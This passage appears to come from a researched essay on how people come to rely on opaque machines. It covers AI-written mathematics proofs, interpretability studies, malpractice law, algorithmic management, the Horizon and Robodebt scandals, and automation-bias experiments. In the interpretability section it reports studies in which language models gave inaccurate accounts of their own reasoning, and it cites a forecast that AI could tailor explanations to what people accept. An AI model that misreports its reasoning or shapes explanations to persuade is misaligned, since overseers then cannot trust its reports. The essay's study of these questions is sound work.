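Mathematics provided a much larger case in October 2026, when the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians often need months or years to review a major result.

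OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step of the argument in formal notation, and a computer checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof that passes may run to thousands of lines that nobody has read, yet mathematicians have excellent reason to accept that the formal theorem is true.

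Even for those results, somebody has to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out about an earlier OpenAI release. If the Lean version contains a definition so narrow that nothing satisfies it, any theorem about all objects of that kind is trivially true, and Lean will accept the proof. Comparing the two statements is far less work than checking a long proof, but only a person who understands the subject can make the comparison.

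Readers had less basis for judging the other manuscripts. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. It revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results had appeared without full verification. The small share of papers withdrawn is a poor guide to how many errors remain, because it reflects only errors found by the next day.

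Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) recounts an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee. A senior colleague of hers looked up a problem that had long interested him and found the text so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal reviewer. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a chatbot model, about another result, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. The chatbot may also be mistaken, so Lee still needed a formal check or a person able to work through the argument to find out whether the machine's proof was correct.

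A certified proof can also leave mathematicians without part of what they wanted. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people who are taken straight to a solution miss the benefits of working towards it, and that the solution was only part of the value of solving the problem. Someone who knows only that a theorem has been certified as true may miss a method in the proof that would solve the next problem.

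Most software comes with no certificate. Programmers usually review one another's changes before adding them to a program, but AI tools can write changes faster than people can read them. Suppose a team can carefully review 50 changes a day, one change in 50 has a serious fault, and reviewers catch three faults out of four. At 50 changes a day, one fault slips through every four days. If AI tools raise the output to 200 changes a day and the team still reads only 50, about 13 faults slip through in the same four days, even if the tools write no worse than people did. The reviewers can see the code and know the language, but they don't have time to read it all.

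Running automatic tests on all 200 changes helps a good deal, but a test covers only what its author thought of. If the same tool writes both the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Unlike a mathematician, who can usually state exactly what a theorem claims, a hospital can rarely state exactly what its booking system should do in every situation. Rosenberg argued similarly in 1980 that the technical remedies of her day, including proofs that a program is correct, mostly dealt with the program, while the trouble lay in the larger system of people, purposes and machines around it.

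Chess players can do without proofs and explanations because they get results quickly. The best chess programs often play "too far past the human frontier" for people to understand fully, according to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, but players trust them because the programs are unquestionably better at chess. A game is over within hours, everyone agrees on who won, and a bad move does no harm beyond losing the game.

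### How far researchers can see inside

Some researchers try to make the learned numbers themselves easier to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models produced particular answers. They broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as the name of a city. They then suppressed or strengthened individual features to see whether the answer changed.

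When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their own method of studying the model gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model's own account of its reasoning is much easier to obtain than a trace of its internal activity, but it may be untrue, as the addition example shows. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how complete this written reasoning is. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at the cases in which a model had used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in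 25 percent of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it in 39 percent.

Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the figures do not measure the newest ones. Written reasoning is still useful because a false step in it gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer. Reasoning without a false step is weaker evidence, because the answer may have depended on something the model left out. Written reasoning may also become harder for people to read as developers change how they train models.

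Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that the window in which AI may remain intelligible to people is narrowing (Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). They give three reasons, according to a summary by 刘 (2026), *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*. AI systems increasingly help to design other AI systems. They also interact with one another in large groups, and these exchanges may drift away from human language. Finally, they are learning more and more about how people behave.

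AI systems could undo the benefit of explanations by learning what people find convincing. The doctor gains from seeing the program's reasons only because bad reasons tend to look bad. Horvitz and West fear that AI output will increasingly fit what people expect rather than what is true. A system that had learned which explanations doctors accept could give one with every answer, including the 100 wrong ones. This is a forecast by two experts, and the experiments on hints and addition do not establish it. They show that models' explanations can be incomplete or false, but not that models tailor them to what people expect.

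Horvitz and West also think people must monitor how AI systems change people's goals and judgement, as well as what the systems do. They say people must also stay willing and able to question the systems. For example, a hospital that recorded only the program's errors would not notice if its doctors stopped checking for them.

### The comparison with doctors, drugs and aircraft

Most people cannot explain how an anaesthetic works or why a surgeon cuts where she does. They still have operations, and few think that surgeons rule them. If this is sensible, it is hard to see why people should need an explanation before they rely on a machine.

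The philosopher John Hardwig defended such reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even if the person does not know those reasons and could not follow them. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. On his view, a layman who insists on thinking everything through for himself is often less rational than one who defers to experts, because his own conclusions will have worse support.

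In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument that where medical causes are only partly understood, tested accuracy should count for more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. London argued that preferring explainable but less accurate systems would harm patients.

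Medical history supports him, because patients have died from treatments that had convincing explanations. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. A controlled trial then found more deaths among patients on two of these drugs than among those on a placebo. Physicists also manage without full understanding. Crooked Timber cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys's point that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even though in practice nobody could follow how the simulations produced their results.

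These arguments refute the view that relying on an opaque machine is irrational in itself. But they do not show that every opaque machine deserves the trust people give to surgeons and aspirin, because the reasons for that trust may not apply to a machine.

Old trials of aspirin still apply because this year's tablets contain the same molecule as last year's. But a company can change a medical program overnight, and a hospital can buy new scanners, so last year's test may not show how well the program works today. In one respect a program is easier to test than a surgeon, because every copy is identical, while each surgeon has to be tested separately. But if the test misses a fault, every hospital that uses the program has that fault.

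Credentials are also weaker evidence of ability in general-purpose AI systems than in people. A medical examination is a good test of people because those who pass can usually do many simpler things that it doesn't cover. An AI system's abilities are so uneven that it may pass and still fail at some of those simpler things.

A careless surgeon can lose her licence, and an aircraft maker may have to pay for a crash. Many scientific publishers refuse to accept a language model as an author because it cannot take responsibility for what it writes. The people behind a machine can accept responsibility for it or be made to. In its August 2026 release *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts. But a false proof does little more than embarrass a company. An injured patient needs someone who must pay compensation,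 and the machine's maker, the hospital and the doctor can each blame the others. Rosenberg asked who could be responsible for systems that had evolved into their present form and had no identifiable author.

Patients who doubt a surgeon can ask another one, ideally someone who trained elsewhere. A second program is useful as a second opinion only if it makes different mistakes, and two programs that learned from the same images may make the same ones. Independent mathematicians can give a second opinion on OpenAI's manuscripts, but they need time to check them. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted on the release had not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

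Aircraft passengers benefit from other people's understanding. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can often trace the accident to a cracked part or a misleading instrument, and engineers can then correct it in every aircraft of that type. In Hardwig's account, too, a layman's trust ultimately rests on someone who knows the reasons for a claim. With a learned model, there may be no such person. Doctors managed without such understanding when they prescribed aspirin, but only because they could observe its effects in very large numbers of patients.

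A fracture program can have most of these supports. A hospital can test an unchanging version on its own patients, hold the maker to a contract and have radiologists reread a sample of the images. A general-purpose system that advises a ministry on pensions has far fewer of them. Its maker may replace it several times before the first results are known, rival systems may have been trained on much the same text, and no one will know what would have happened under a different policy.

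## How law, employers and public offices make people follow machine outputs

A doctor may have good evidence that a program is wrong and still follow it, because she fears the consequences for herself if she overrides it and is mistaken. She is then in the same position as a delivery driver whose employer docks his pay for leaving the machine's route.

### How malpractice law could discourage overriding

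Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argued that American malpractice law could push doctors out of diagnosis without anyone intending it. A doctor commits malpractice if she harms a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same circumstances. Lawyers call that benchmark the standard of care.

The process begins when tests show that a program diagnoses an illness better than the average specialist. Hospitals can adopt such a program faster than most medical inventions because they only have to send images to a remote computer. A hospital that doesn't use the program will find it hard to argue that it is too expensive.

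The standard of care then shifts. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner negligent because the boat had no working radio to receive storm warnings, although tugs did not customarily carry one. He wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. Doctors long had more protection than tug owners because courts mostly asked whether they had done what other doctors did, but by 2009 almost half of the American states had moved to a test of reasonable care. The standard can change greatly, as it did for X-rays. In 1910 a court in Washington state heard that doctors used them only as a matter of extreme care, and it declined to treat the lack of one as decisive. By 1961 the state's courts clearly expected an X-ray when a patient had an injury.

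Once a diagnostic program is part of the standard of care, a doctor takes a legal risk by overriding it. If the patient is then harmed, the patient's lawyer can point out that the program is right more often than she is, whereas if she follows the program and it is wrong, she can reply that she did what a competent doctor does. Froomkin and colleagues expected that, except in the most obvious cases, only a courageous doctor would overrule the machine, and that insurers would be reluctant to let her. They thought she would still be negligent if she accepted a ludicrous diagnosis.

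Fear of losing a lawsuit can lead a doctor to follow a program she thinks is wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a patient needs one of two treatments, the wrong one does equal harm either way, and every harmed patient sues. Juries blame the doctor in 70 percent of the cases in which she overrode the program and in 50 percent of those in which she followed it. The patient would want her to override whenever she is more than 50 percent sure the program is wrong, but to minimize her own risk of losing a lawsuit, she should override only when she is more than 58 percent sure. If following the program becomes the accepted standard and juries blame only 10 percent of the doctors who followed it, that threshold rises to about 88 percent. A doctor who is 80 percent sure the program is wrong would then protect herself by giving the treatment she thinks will probably fail.

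In the last stage, doctors no longer make the decisions. A hospital that pays for both the program and a specialist who rarely dares to disagree with it can save money by cutting the specialist. Froomkin and colleagues expected demand for such specialists to fall, and fewer new ones to be trained as a result. Developers would eventually be training later programs mostly on records of the machine's own diagnoses, so a consistent mistake might never be discovered.

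This argument is weakest where it moves from having to consult the machine to having to obey it. Courts made doctors take X-rays, but not agree with any particular reading of them. A court could likewise expect a doctor to run the program and still accept her reasons for rejecting its answer. Froomkin and colleagues wanted a similar standard of care, requiring both the machine and a meaningful review by a doctor, though they admitted that it would be expensive. They wrote that either legislators or judges could set that standard, and that lawsuits might be a good way to work out how much review is enough.

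The law can also bind doctors to a technology that turns out to be no better. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve both deaths in labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but juries kept finding against doctors, and hospitals came to use the monitors in about 85 percent of American births.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

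Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it when the system recommended standard care, and about equally either way when it recommended something else. These results did not support legal scholars' warnings that doctors who followed unusual advice from a machine would be more exposed to lawsuits.

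Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the medical experts whom German courts appoint, whose opinions often settle a case. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor either accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI recommended. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

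The effect of disagreeing with the machine is clearest if one compares doctors who gave the same dose. These are the Americans' average ratings:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

A doctor's rating fell 0.42 points if she went against the machine, whichever dose she gave, and 0.29 points if she gave the nonstandard dose. A doctor who did both received the lowest rating.

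Even that doctor's average rating was above the midpoint of 4, and a rating of reasonableness isn't a verdict. German physicians were more lenient, and their lowest average rating was 5.31. They also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it. The experiment used one story about one disease, and the answers date from 2023 and 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

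An experiment on radiology found larger effects. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which was led by Brown researcher Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions an AI system had found the abnormality, in others it had also missed it, and in a control version the radiologist had worked without AI. In the brain-bleed case, 73 percent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 percent when the AI had missed it. In the cancer case, the figures were 79 and 64 percent.

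Some participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient then fell from 73 to 49 percent. It also fell in the cancer case, but that drop could be due to chance. People may therefore accept that a doctor had grounds to overrule a machine if they know how often it errs, which is roughly what the override rule would recommend. A doctor whose hospital has never measured the program's errors could not offer this defence.

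The radiologist's workflow also affects whether people blame her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up from March 2026 with 282 participants and the same missed brain bleed. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53 percent when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's answer. She reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the participants were partly judging how much care she had taken. Reading twice costs more, however, and most participants still blamed her when she did.

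The radiology results point to pressure on radiologists to accept the machine's alarms. A radiologist who dismisses a true alarm faces a patient with brain damage and a record that the AI was right, while accepting a false alarm usually means another scan for the patient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that the radiologist's caution causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. The experiments give less reason to think that doctors will accept an all-clear they doubt, since half the participants blamed the radiologist even when the AI had also missed the bleed.

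All of these stories begin with an injured patient, as lawsuits do. Juries don't hear about patients whom doctors saved by overruling the machine, because those patients have no reason to sue.

### What courts have decided so far

No known court ruling requires a doctor to follow an AI system's diagnosis. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, a doctor who does not use AI is not yet negligent, because its use is not yet customary. The review also repeats a report that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

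English law may also resist the shift that Froomkin and colleagues predicted. Under a rule from 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, and since 1997 judges have also asked whether that opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors are not obliged to use a program or defer to it merely because it performs better on average. In her view, such a duty arises only if an institution has endorsed the program and the doctor has enough information to judge it. Otherwise, good average results could hide systematic harm to minority groups for whom the program works badly.

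Clinical guidelines may soon endorse programs that advise doctors. English judges already treat such guidelines as strong evidence of good practice, and a doctor who departs from them without explanation risks a finding of negligence. If a national guideline recommended a program, she could still override its advice, but she would need to write down why. That is a lighter burden than a duty to obey, but it takes time that she would save by agreeing with the program.

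Contracts also push responsibility towards the doctor. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an American case about heart-screening software, the court relied on a licence under which the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans. So a clinic may keep the formal authority to decide, and the resulting liability, even if its doctors have stopped disagreeing with the software.

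In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. It also wanted hospitals and others who require the use of a product to be held responsible for the harm it causes (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Protecting physicians could give them even more reason to follow the machine if they are safe from lawsuits when they follow it but can be sued when they override it.

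### Software as a supervisor

An employee who disagrees with a machine may lose her job without a court being involved. Some employers now require staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was a basic expectation, that performance reviews would cover it, and that teams asking for more staff had to show why AI could not do the work. Later that year Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who had not started using AI coding tools by his deadline and had no good reason for the delay.

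Requiring people to use a tool is different from requiring them to accept its answers. A programmer at either company could ask an AI tool for code and throw it away. But if her manager also expects her to produce twice as much as before, she can't check everything the tool writes, and how much of it she accepts depends on that target.

Other software directs workers itself by assigning tasks, setting the pace, measuring results and proposing penalties. Researchers call this algorithmic management. In a survey of more than 6,000 firms published in 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, managers at 90 percent of the American firms reported using at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. The definition was broad enough to include ordinary scheduling software, so the figures do not show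 how many firms leave management to machines. Managers mostly thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter said they could not easily follow the tools' logic.

In a letter that *The Verge* published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. However, a supervisor has to justify the decision only when overriding a dismissal. European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by machine, which gives employers there a reason to put a manager's name on each dismissal, even if the manager has not considered the case.

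The software in these cases need not be good at the worker's job. The warehouse system records how many items a person scanned in an hour, but may not record that she stopped to help a colleague who had fallen. Bratus and Shubina (2015), in *Computerization, Discretion, Freedom*, argue that people whose work passes through a computer start to consider how things will look in its records when they act, though those records never capture the whole situation.

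In one case, a nurse in a hospital emergency department went to fetch urgently needed drugs from an automated dispenser and found an error message and a dead keyboard. After a failed upgrade, messages between the dispensers and a central computer had overwhelmed the system. The hospital kept an emergency chest for cardiac arrests, but it did not contain the drugs this patient needed to prevent one. Staff found some of them on top of another dispenser, a runner brought the rest from the pharmacy, and the patient improved. Nurses and emergency doctors had raised safety objections beforehand, but managers had dismissed the objections as obstructive.

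After the failure, nurses began to hoard drugs, which protected patients but defeated the stock control the hospital had bought the machines for. Workers often get round a bad system in this way, and this limits the power of software over them, but only where the rule can be broken. A warehouse worker, for example, cannot hide an hour in which she scanned nothing. Bratus and Shubina think that people learn helplessness from rules they cannot bend even when they clearly see that they should. They support this with striking cases but do not measure how often it happens.

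### Horizon and Robodebt

Two government scandals show what can happen when an office treats a computer's output as true and leaves the individual to disprove it.

From 1999 the Post Office in Britain gave its branches an accounting system called Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent contractors, had to make up any shortfalls they were responsible for, and the Post Office held them responsible for the shortfalls Horizon displayed. Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. A sub-postmaster who counted her cash and found that Horizon was wrong had no button to dispute the figure. To go on trading, she had to pay in the money or accept the debt. Many sub-postmasters used their savings to cover losses that had never occurred.

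The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, took about 700 sub-postmasters and staff to court between 1999 and 2015. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those prosecuted by other authorities, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it had proved cumbersome, and courts then relied on the presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

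That presumption saves time when the machine is a pocket calculator. In the Horizon cases, the evidence against it was in error logs and engineers' reports that Fujitsu and the Post Office held. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. A sub-postmaster might know that she had taken nothing and still be unable to say what had gone wrong in the software. The convictions also came about because the Post Office failed in its duty to disclose what it knew, and because many defendants pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge in the hope of avoiding prison.

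In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software had caused false shortfalls, and likened the organisation's earlier denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Some sub-postmasters had already gone to prison, and others had died before their names were cleared. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

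Horizon had faults that its operators concealed, but the Australian scheme known as Robodebt did the calculations it was designed to do. From 2015 the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

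Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Tax office records show that she earned A$13,000 that year, so the program assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then counts A$6,500 as undeclared income and calculates that she was overpaid. The calculation works only for people with a steady income, which people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have.

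Officials had earlier treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government instead sent the person a letter. Unless the person produced payslips that might be several years old, the government treated the averaged figure as their income and demanded repayment. This moved the burden of proof from an office with legal powers to collect evidence to people who often had none left. The government eventually conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, an official inquiry with power to compel evidence, condemned the scheme as crude and cruel.

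Neither system outperformed people. A bookkeeper with access to the transactions could have found many of Horizon's errors, and any welfare officer could see that an annual average is a poor guide to income in a given fortnight. People had to accept the outputs because the Post Office and the Australian government had the power to enforce them and left those affected to prove them wrong. In the numbered argument about dependence, people come to accept machines' decisions because those decisions are better. Institutions can impose decisions without that step, so the machines need no particular ability. But a court or a legislature can also lift what a rule has imposed. This happened in both countries without anyone having to relearn a lost skill first, though in Britain it took two decades.

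### The case for binding rules

People who decide without binding rules can also do great harm. In 2007, the American law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. A difference that large is very hard to explain by the merits of the cases. An applicant who is assigned to the first judge is subject to his discretion, and may reasonably prefer a fixed procedure, even a mediocre one, that treats her like everyone else.

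Experts can be careless too. Froomkin and colleagues cite estimates that doctors make diagnostic errors in 5 to 20 percent of encounters with patients, often because they settle on their first idea. Fear of a lawsuit can make such doctors check their diagnoses, and the court rulings on X-rays presumably spared many patients a badly set bone. If a program really is better than doctors, patients benefit when fear of a lawsuit stops a doctor from wrongly overruling it. Froomkin and colleagues considered a rule that would protect doctors who overrule a machine unless they are grossly negligent, and concluded that more patients would probably suffer because a doctor had ignored a correct diagnosis.

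This case is strong when somebody has shown that the machine is better at the task and when the rule restrains the more powerful party. The Miami judge is more powerful than the applicant, so a rule that binds him protects her. Horizon's figures bound sub-postmasters, but the Post Office could still ignore their complaints. Australian law already required officials to assess the student's benefit by what she earned in each fortnight, which would have protected her if they had followed it. They broke that law, and people finally got their money back by appealing to it.

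## How people come to defer to machines and lose skill

A court or parliament can lift a rule that makes people follow a machine, but doing so does not restore the skills they lost under it. Suppose a hospital makes a doctor accept a program's answers about fractures for five years and then drops the requirement. She is then allowed to override the program, but she is out of practice because she has hardly read an X-ray herself in that time.

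The argument that people come to depend on machines relies on a feedback loop. For example, when a program reads medical images, the doctor practises less. She gets worse at reading them and trusts her own judgment less, so she accepts more of the program's answers and practises even less.

A person who sensibly applies the override rule would keep this loop going. The doctor who was right 80 percent of the time needed evidence with a factor of 2.25 before overriding the 90 percent program. If her accuracy falls to 60 percent and their errors are still independent, she will be right in only 60 of their 420 disagreements per 1,000 cases, and the factor she needs will rise to 6. She then has much better reason to follow the program, even though it has not improved. Someone who starts following a machine because it is better could therefore end up with no alternative to following it.

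Experiments show fairly clearly that people defer to machines that are wrong. The evidence that they lose skill as a result is more mixed, and no known study has followed the same people from deferring, to losing skill, to deferring more because of that loss.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that the researchers said came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, beginners chose correctly 20 percent of the time and very experienced radiologists 46 percent. No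 patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists might have taken more care in a clinic.

Chatbots have since let researchers test the same tendency in general reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others with equal confidence.

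The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The third had 450, and some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These are the percentages of puzzles that people solved:

| Experiment | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
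| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 percent of the time. People with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 among people without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave call this deference "cognitive surrender", which they distinguish from giving a calculator a sum while still thinking about the problem.

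The figure of 80 percent overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make without help, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 31 percent is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so this fall suggests that it turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 percent of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. "Surrender" also describes a state of mind that the experiments did not observe. Some participants may have thought about the chatbot's answer and found it convincing.

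Deferring to the chatbot also improved people's results overall, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, more than people without it. With the same level of trust, they would have done better with any chatbot that was right more than 36 percent of the time than with none. They had no warning that this one would be so unreliable, and experience with ordinary chatbots may have given them good reason to expect right answers.

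Payment and feedback made people more careful. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they received, up from 20 percent, but still accepted most of them. They also solved more puzzles on their own, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them. They averaged about 63 percent with it and 64 percent without it. Payment and feedback were introduced together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which made the difference, and feedback this quick is rare in working life.

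In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Working alone, they solved 33 percent of the puzzles, compared with 47 percent for people with unlimited time. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71 percent when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong. An official with 14 seconds for each benefit decision may likewise do very well or very badly depending on whether the machine is right.

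### Doctors who receive bad advice

Doctors have years of training in diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had also taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

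Physicians given chatbot recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given unaltered recommendations scored 85 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20). If all the harm occurred in the three cases with errors, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. They did not have to look at the recommendations, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice does, but it does not show that the physicians would have done better with no advice, because it had no group without a chatbot.

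Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included a group that received no explanation from the AI. The 111 medical students diagnosed less accurately after reading misleading explanations, but correct explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they could not have used their confidence to tell when to check. Correct help can still benefit beginners, as the rheumatology students in the earlier trial gained a great deal from a model.

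Experience seems to protect people from deferring to machines. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) twice, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On scans where the system had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

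The study had so few readers that one unusually stubborn expert could have changed the result, but the mammography experiment showed a similar difference between beginners and experts. Both results fit the idea behind the loop, that people with less skill are less able to resist a wrong answer. Neither study tested whether experts who lose skill become as easy to mislead as beginners. They might not, because they might still remember the kinds of mistakes that machines make.

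Physicians and laypeople both deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A hospital that shows doctors the AI's answer first to save time therefore makes them less likely to catch its mistakes.

A warning beside a machine's answer can help people avoid its mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained errors. Some of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. They scored an average of 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw neither (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light was based on ratings by three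 other AI models, so physicians who heeded it may have been deferring to those models instead.

In both physician trials, half the recommendations in the error condition were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors who use a good program will see fewer errors, but they may be worse at catching them because they have stopped expecting any. An experiment with six cases is too short to test how a doctor responds to a wrong answer after 200 right ones.

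### Whether experienced people lose skill

Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. A doctor who read X-rays for twenty years before a program began reading them may become rusty, but she knows what a careful reading involves and can probably recover her skill with practice. A doctor who trained with the program never acquired that skill and may not notice that she lacks it.

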